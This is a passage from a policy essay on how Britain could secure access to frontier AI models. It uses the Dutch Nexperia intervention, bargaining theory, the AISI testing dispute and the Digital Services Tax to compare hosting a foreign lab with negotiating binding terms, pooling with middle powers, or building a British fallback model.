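On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions for up to a year, including any to move assets or technology abroad. The state did not take Wingtech's shares or run the factories. In separate proceedings that Nexperia's own executives had started, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang in early October and put almost all of Wingtech's shares under independent management.

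On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of them to China to be cut up and packaged. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. The Chinese unit stopped following instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, which stopped sending it wafers.

China began allowing civilian shipments in November after talks with the United States, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The suspension didn't return control of the company to its owner, because the court's measures remained in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia and kept Zhang suspended. By then the company's European and Chinese halves were operating largely separately.

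The Dutch had some success in keeping the European factories and technology in place, but they could not keep finished chips coming, because the last stage of production was in China. A British minister would be in a far weaker position with Gemini, since Google controls every stage of running the model from outside the country. Unlike the head office bound by the Dutch order, which had its own factories in Europe, the research contractor that a British order would bind depends on its customer's computers.

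Retaliation would also take effect faster. Carmakers had some chips in stock, which gave the Dutch and Chinese governments several weeks to negotiate. Nobody can stockpile answers from an online model, and in June 2026 Anthropic's users lost access within hours.

Britain would also be acting against Washington, whereas the Netherlands had Washington's sympathy because American officials had told the Dutch before the intervention that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape American trade restrictions. But the United States is an ally with its own interests in Britain to protect, and might prefer a quiet settlement to a ban. The dispute over AISI's testing in September ended in such a settlement.

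Britain has dealt with Nexperia itself, and got a better result than the Dutch did. Nexperia took full ownership of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales, in July 2021. The National Security and Investment Act was not yet in force, but it let ministers review deals made after a cut-off in November 2020. In November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory, and in 2024 the American company Vishay bought it for $177 million. Vishay got machines that it could run without Nexperia's help, whereas a buyer of Google's London lab would get nothing comparable.

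## What bargaining strength the host has, and what it can do instead

Since Britain would gain little by seizing or buying Google's London lab, it has to persuade Google and Washington to keep supplying it. How well it can do that depends on its fallback, meaning what it would be left with if talks failed, and on theirs. In a standard model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side gets the value of its fallback, and the two split whatever the deal adds. If a deal is worth V in total, Britain's fallback is worth b and Google's is worth g, then:

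Britain's share = b + (V − b − g) ÷ 2 = (V + b − g) ÷ 2

If V is 100, b is 10 and g is 60, Britain gets 25. If Britain threatens to withdraw something, and doing so would lower each side's fallback by 10, to 0 and 50, Britain still gets 25. A threat improves Britain's terms only if carrying it out would hurt Google more than Britain. If Google is the tougher negotiator and takes more than half the gain, carrying out the threat would have to hurt Google even more. Britain can also improve its own fallback. If a domestic model raised b from 10 to 30, Britain would get 35, even if it never had to use the model.

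### What Britain has that Google and Washington want

Google wants British researchers, but ministers can't stop them from working for Google. Ministers could restrict visas or cut university funding, but this would mostly damage British science, and Google could move the jobs to California. Offering the researchers another employer would make more sense. AISI has done this on a small scale by recruiting from DeepMind, which brought it know-how but no known concessions from Google. Hiring many more would be expensive. Staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, so fifty researchers at that price would cost £115 million a year, excluding computing.

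AISI's testing skill is useful to both the labs and the American government. Stan notes that Bloomberg calls AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Offering this skill has probably helped Britain get access to models since 2024, but threatening to withhold it would give Britain almost no leverage, because refusing to test a model would deprive Britain of the information it wanted. Keeping AISI's findings from the Americans would be no better, since the two countries use much of the same software.

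Government contracts are easier to withhold. Turobov (2025) wants the government to give a rising share of its AI spending to domestic firms, on terms that protect control of the data. The ai@cam brief recommends that partnerships with technology companies include joint development and a transfer of knowledge to Britain. A department could, for example, refuse to buy Gemini unless Google trained the department's engineers to run the service on another supplier's model. The department might then pay more or get a worse tool. Procurement rules that Britain and the United States have both agreed to could also limit an outright preference for British suppliers.

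A British contract worth £100 million a year would be small for Google, at less than 0.05% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. The Pentagon has more influence as a customer because it spends far more and the US government can also restrict exports. No British department is known to have used a contract to get earlier or more secure access to a frontier model.

Health data might be worth more to Google, because few countries have a single health service with records on most of the population. The National Health Service (NHS) could offer access in return for a lasting right to use any model trained on the data. But such an exchange can go wrong. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. In 2017 the data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law. Google later took over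 Streams and said in 2021 that it would shut the app down.

A hospital can't take back what a model has already learned from its records. It keeps more bargaining strength if the company has to use the data on the NHS's own secure computers, because the hospital can then end access. Patients could still object. More than a million people in England opted out of sharing their records in the summer of 2021, after the government announced a plan to collect data from family doctors.

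Companies also need sites and electricity for data centres. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, expects cheap and reliable energy to give some middle-sized countries an advantage, as the power needed to train frontier models doubles each year. Britain is poorly placed to benefit because its electricity is expensive and the wait for a grid connection is long. It could still offer a company a faster connection in return for a share of the data centre's computing power. A tenth of the chips that Nscale planned for Loughton would have slightly more computing power than Isambard-AI. But a company that disliked the terms could build in Norway or Texas, and no developer is known to have accepted such a condition in Britain.

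Washington may care more about diplomatic support, particularly during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to Butcher, President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Britain could therefore offer to soften its plans for common safety standards in exchange for reliable access to models, but it would then give up rules it considers necessary for its own safety.

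### Whether lobbying restored AISI's access

AISI reportedly regained its early access in October, which appears to be British diplomacy's best result. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, credits Narayan's lobbying. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had also met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before the restriction became public.

However, American policy may have been changing anyway. The Reuters report in The Straits Times doesn't mention lobbying, and describes the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The labs also had their own reasons to want AISI's tests. The White House had presented its request as a matter of timing, in which American testers would go first and partners would follow. If the American tests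 were finished, some of the restriction would have ended without pressure from London.

Lobbying probably helped, because someone in Washington had to decide to restore AISI's access, and a minister who kept asking made that more likely. It is hard to say how much. If the Telegraph's information came from British officials, they had an obvious reason to credit their own minister. It is also unclear whether the Japanese and Canadian testing institutes got the same permission that week. If they did, the change was probably general, but if only AISI did, its skill or Britain's lobbying would be a better explanation. Neither Butcher nor Reuters suggests that Britain used Google DeepMind's London headquarters as an argument.

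### The stalled technology deal

The United States has put pressure on Britain too. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common AI standards, and exports of data centres and AI models. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal fell through almost immediately over American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's Digital Services Tax. Talks restarted in February 2026, but the disputes over tax and online safety continue, and companies have abandoned some of the investments.

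The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with digital revenues above £500 million worldwide, of which more than £25 million comes from British users. American officials argued from the start that it discriminated against companies such as Google and Amazon, and the US government has now threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

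Britain sold about £60 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, while the tax raises less than £1 billion a year. A large tariff on those goods would also hurt American importers, but it would cost Britain far more than the tax raises. By Nash's reasoning, this is a strong threat. Yet Britain has so far kept the tax, though it has not got its technology deal either. Kirkwood reports that Keir Starmer's government nearly cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs, and that Burnham's was willing to discuss it in August, though perhaps only to replace it once there was a global solution.

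The dispute shows that Washington is willing to tie cooperation on AI to farming, tax and online speech. Hosting Google's main AI lab did not prevent this, and Google, which pays the tax, would gain if Britain gave in. Hosting a lab also gives the company influence over the host, because a large employer in London can lobby British ministers.

The tax may be Britain's best bargaining asset, because Google and Washington both want it gone and Parliament can abolish it. But once it was abolished, Britain could find it very hard to bring back under the threat of tariffs, while the Commerce Department can cut off Britain's access to a model with one letter. Britain would therefore do better to reduce the tax in stages, or to trade it for something equally hard to reverse, such as a copy of a frontier model on British machines.

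### Accepting dependence on better terms

The Tony Blair Institute makes the best case for accepting dependence. It expects economies of scale to keep frontier development concentrated among a few developers, which would make self-sufficiency slow and expensive even where it was possible. Britain could spend billions on a poor imitation of Gemini while other countries used Gemini itself to improve their hospitals.

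In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Allas (2026) adds that people usually underestimate the alternatives. She cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that is concentrated among a few suppliers. In her view, the useful question is which parts and uses of AI are worth paying to control. A marketing department can tolerate a week without its best model, but a hospital that uses one to check prescriptions may not be able to.

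The events of June 2026 partly support Allas, because British companies that lost Anthropic's best models could switch to OpenAI or Google. But all three companies are American, so if Washington restricted every American frontier model at once, the remaining choices would be mainly Chinese, and a few weaker European ones. The McKinsey finding also concerns whether another supplier exists, not how quickly a buyer could switch to it.

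The Council for Science and Technology, which gives the government scientific advice, wrote to the AI minister in July 2026, and the government published the advice in October. The council wants trusted access to leading models, but also some domestic strength, with investment in skills, data and public trust (EconoTimes, *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, 2026). It warned that without urgent action Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). Such a customer may get good service, but a country with no alternative is badly placed to demand a binding contract.

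### Pooling capability with other middle powers

IPPR wants Britain to manage its dependence by working with other middle powers, countries that have substantial resources but can't match the United States or China. It thinks Britain alone is unlikely to control a chokepoint (a part of the supply chain that others need and can't easily replace), even with ambitious reform. But a group of countries that each contributed something important could become indispensable.

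Some likely partners already control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. Britain's closest equivalent is Arm, a Cambridge company whose chip designs Nvidia and Google both use. But SoftBank, a Japanese company, owns most of Arm, so ministers who wanted to use it for bargaining would face many of the problems they have with Google DeepMind.

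If Washington barred Britain from frontier models, the group could threaten to delay exports of chipmaking machines and memory. This would badly hurt American AI companies, but also ASML and the Korean memory makers, which earn a great deal from them. Dutch ministers would have to accept losses for Dutch business so that British hospitals could use Gemini. The United States could offer each member a separate deal, and the first to accept would weaken the rest. A 2023 European Union law allows a joint response to economic pressure on a member state, but it doesn't cover Britain.

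Even a country with a chokepoint may not control its use. From 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Britain would also struggle to create a new chokepoint. Chatham House points out that finding a niche takes large investment and good judgement about where frontier AI is heading, and that nobody knows which companies will matter most in the 2030s.

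Pooling is more promising for safety testing. Turobov proposes that Britain lead a coalition of middle powers in writing compatible AI standards. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 310 million people, nearly as many as the United States. If all five required AISI or a partner institute to test a model before it went on sale, Google would lose access to a much larger market by refusing than if Britain acted alone. The companies might even welcome one set of tests instead of five. The countries would still need to agree on what the tests were for, and an American order could still stop a company from submitting its model.

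A coalition could also train its own model. But American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and China has much of the rest. The partners would have to buy many more chips, mostly from Nvidia, and decide whose data centres and companies would get the money. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists sharing sovereignty as one of four strategies, along with specialising, siding with one superpower, and hedging by using AI from several countries. Britain could combine some of these, and hedging is the easiest to start alone.

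### Building a British fallback

George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants the country to have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He accepts that the institute can't match the big labs' budgets, but says it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). In November 2026, CETaS, the institute's security research centre, proposed a medium-sized British model with openly published weights.

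A smaller model needs much less computing power. Suppose the British model had 30 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Isambard-AI could complete the final training run in about two weeks. At one byte per weight, the model would fit in the memory of a single chip. Isambard-AI could complete about 780,000 long tasks a day with it, more than one for every British civil servant. The same assumptions gave 235,000 a day for a large frontier model. The smaller model's answers would be worse, but many users would prefer it to having no model during a cut-off.

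Cosine's Lumen Sovereign is an early test of whether a British company can do this. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that BT, HSBC, BAE and others signed up to the project in June. These large customers could give Cosine realistic tasks to train the model on and some assurance of sales. But Lumen Sovereign is a model for writing code, so it wouldn't necessarily help a hospital or a tax office.

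The main objection is that Britain can already download better models for free. A British model with 30 billion weights would probably be well behind the best Chinese open models, which have a trillion weights or more. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing* argues that countries such as Britain and Japan should make open-source AI a national priority, and that they can compete without building a frontier model.

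A domestic model has some advantages over a downloaded one. Its developers would know what data they had trained it on, which would make hidden faults or deliberate tampering less likely. They would also learn how to build the next version. This would matter if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, or if Washington pressed its allies not to use them, as it did with Huawei's telephone equipment. Chatham House warns that middle powers can still become dependent on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's.

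Both kinds of fallback need regular testing. A hospital might run its software on the fallback for one day every few months, compare the errors with those of its usual model, and fix whatever stops working. Without such tests, it could discover during a real cut-off that its software works only with Gemini.

### The government's plan and its money

The government has adopted parts of several of these positions. Its AI sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chip capabilities, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. Isambard-AI cost £225 million. If the whole £750 million bought chips two and a half times as fast as Isambard-AI's at the same price per chip, the new machine would have about eight times Isambard-AI's computing power. It could complete a training run the size of Grok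 4's in under a year. This estimate is optimistic, because newer chips cost more and part of the money is for domestic chip capabilities.

At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure in 2026, £1.1 billion would last about two weeks. In September, British technology executives called for £20 billion in an open letter (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*), which would cover about eight months of that spending. This would not buy Britain a lasting place at the frontier, but it could pay for a very good fallback.

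In *Who owns the future?*, Darling (2026) reports that more than a third of the companies backed by the British government's flagship AI fund are American-owned, according to documents released under freedom of information law. Their share of the fund's money could be higher or lower. Some may be British start-ups whose founders set up an American parent to attract investors. American-owned companies can still create jobs and useful products in Britain, but their parents are subject to American law, so the fund may be repeating on a small scale what happened with DeepMind.

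The British government could attach conditions to its funding for AI companies. It already holds special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce that help keep them under British control. A similar share in an AI company could let ministers block a foreign sale, and a grant could require the company to keep a usable copy of its model in Britain. Investors would probably pay less for a company with such conditions, and some founders would refuse the money.

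It is hard to judge how much to spend without knowing what a cut-off would cost. The Cabinet Office has reportedly asked for an estimate of the cost of losing frontier models. Such a figure would fit into a simple calculation:

yearly value of a fallback = yearly chance of a cut-off × cost of the cut-off × share of the cost that the fallback avoids

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost Britain £5 billion, and a fallback would avoid 40% of the damage. The fallback would then be worth up to £200 million a year. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will change as more services come to depend on AI. The calculation leaves out the better terms that Britain could negotiate if it had a fallback.

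### How the options compare

The table sets hosting a lab beside the alternatives, for each of the six kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Hosting a foreign-owned lab | Negotiating binding terms | Pooling with middle powers | Building a British model | Running existing open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public use | Same as for customers abroad | Same, with guaranteed capacity | Same, plus any shared model | Yes, but a weaker model | Yes, but some months behind |
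| Priority access | Promised, not enforceable | Enforceable against the company | Possible through joint bargaining | Only to the British model | No |
| Pre-release testing | Yes, but no clear advantage over labs abroad | Could become a duty | Stronger joint demand | Only of the British model | No |
| Assured supply | No | Against the company, but not an American order | Perhaps, if members act together | Yes | Yes, for the downloaded version |
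| Possession of the weights | No | Only if the contract provides a copy | Only of shared models | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to build a successor | Skilled people, but no computers | No | Possible, but slow and expensive | Yes, below the frontier | Can adapt the model, but not replace it with a much better one |

Only a British model or an open one gives Britain a supply it controls from the first day. Neither gives it an early look at what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will release next, so Britain needs good relations with those companies even if its fallback works perfectly. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that businesses that host their own systems and can switch models may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". They can keep working through a dispute, but someone else still controls the most capable models.

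Open models are the obvious first option, because the weights are free and a department can install them within weeks. Britain would have to pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and AISI would need to check the models for security faults. Open models would protect Britain least in cyber defence, where being several months behind the frontier could leave British systems exposed to attackers with a newer model.

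A British model would take longer and cost more, but a public project could hire some of Google's researchers in London to build it. Hosting the lab could help Britain build a fallback in this way, if the government has computers for them to use and can afford their salaries.
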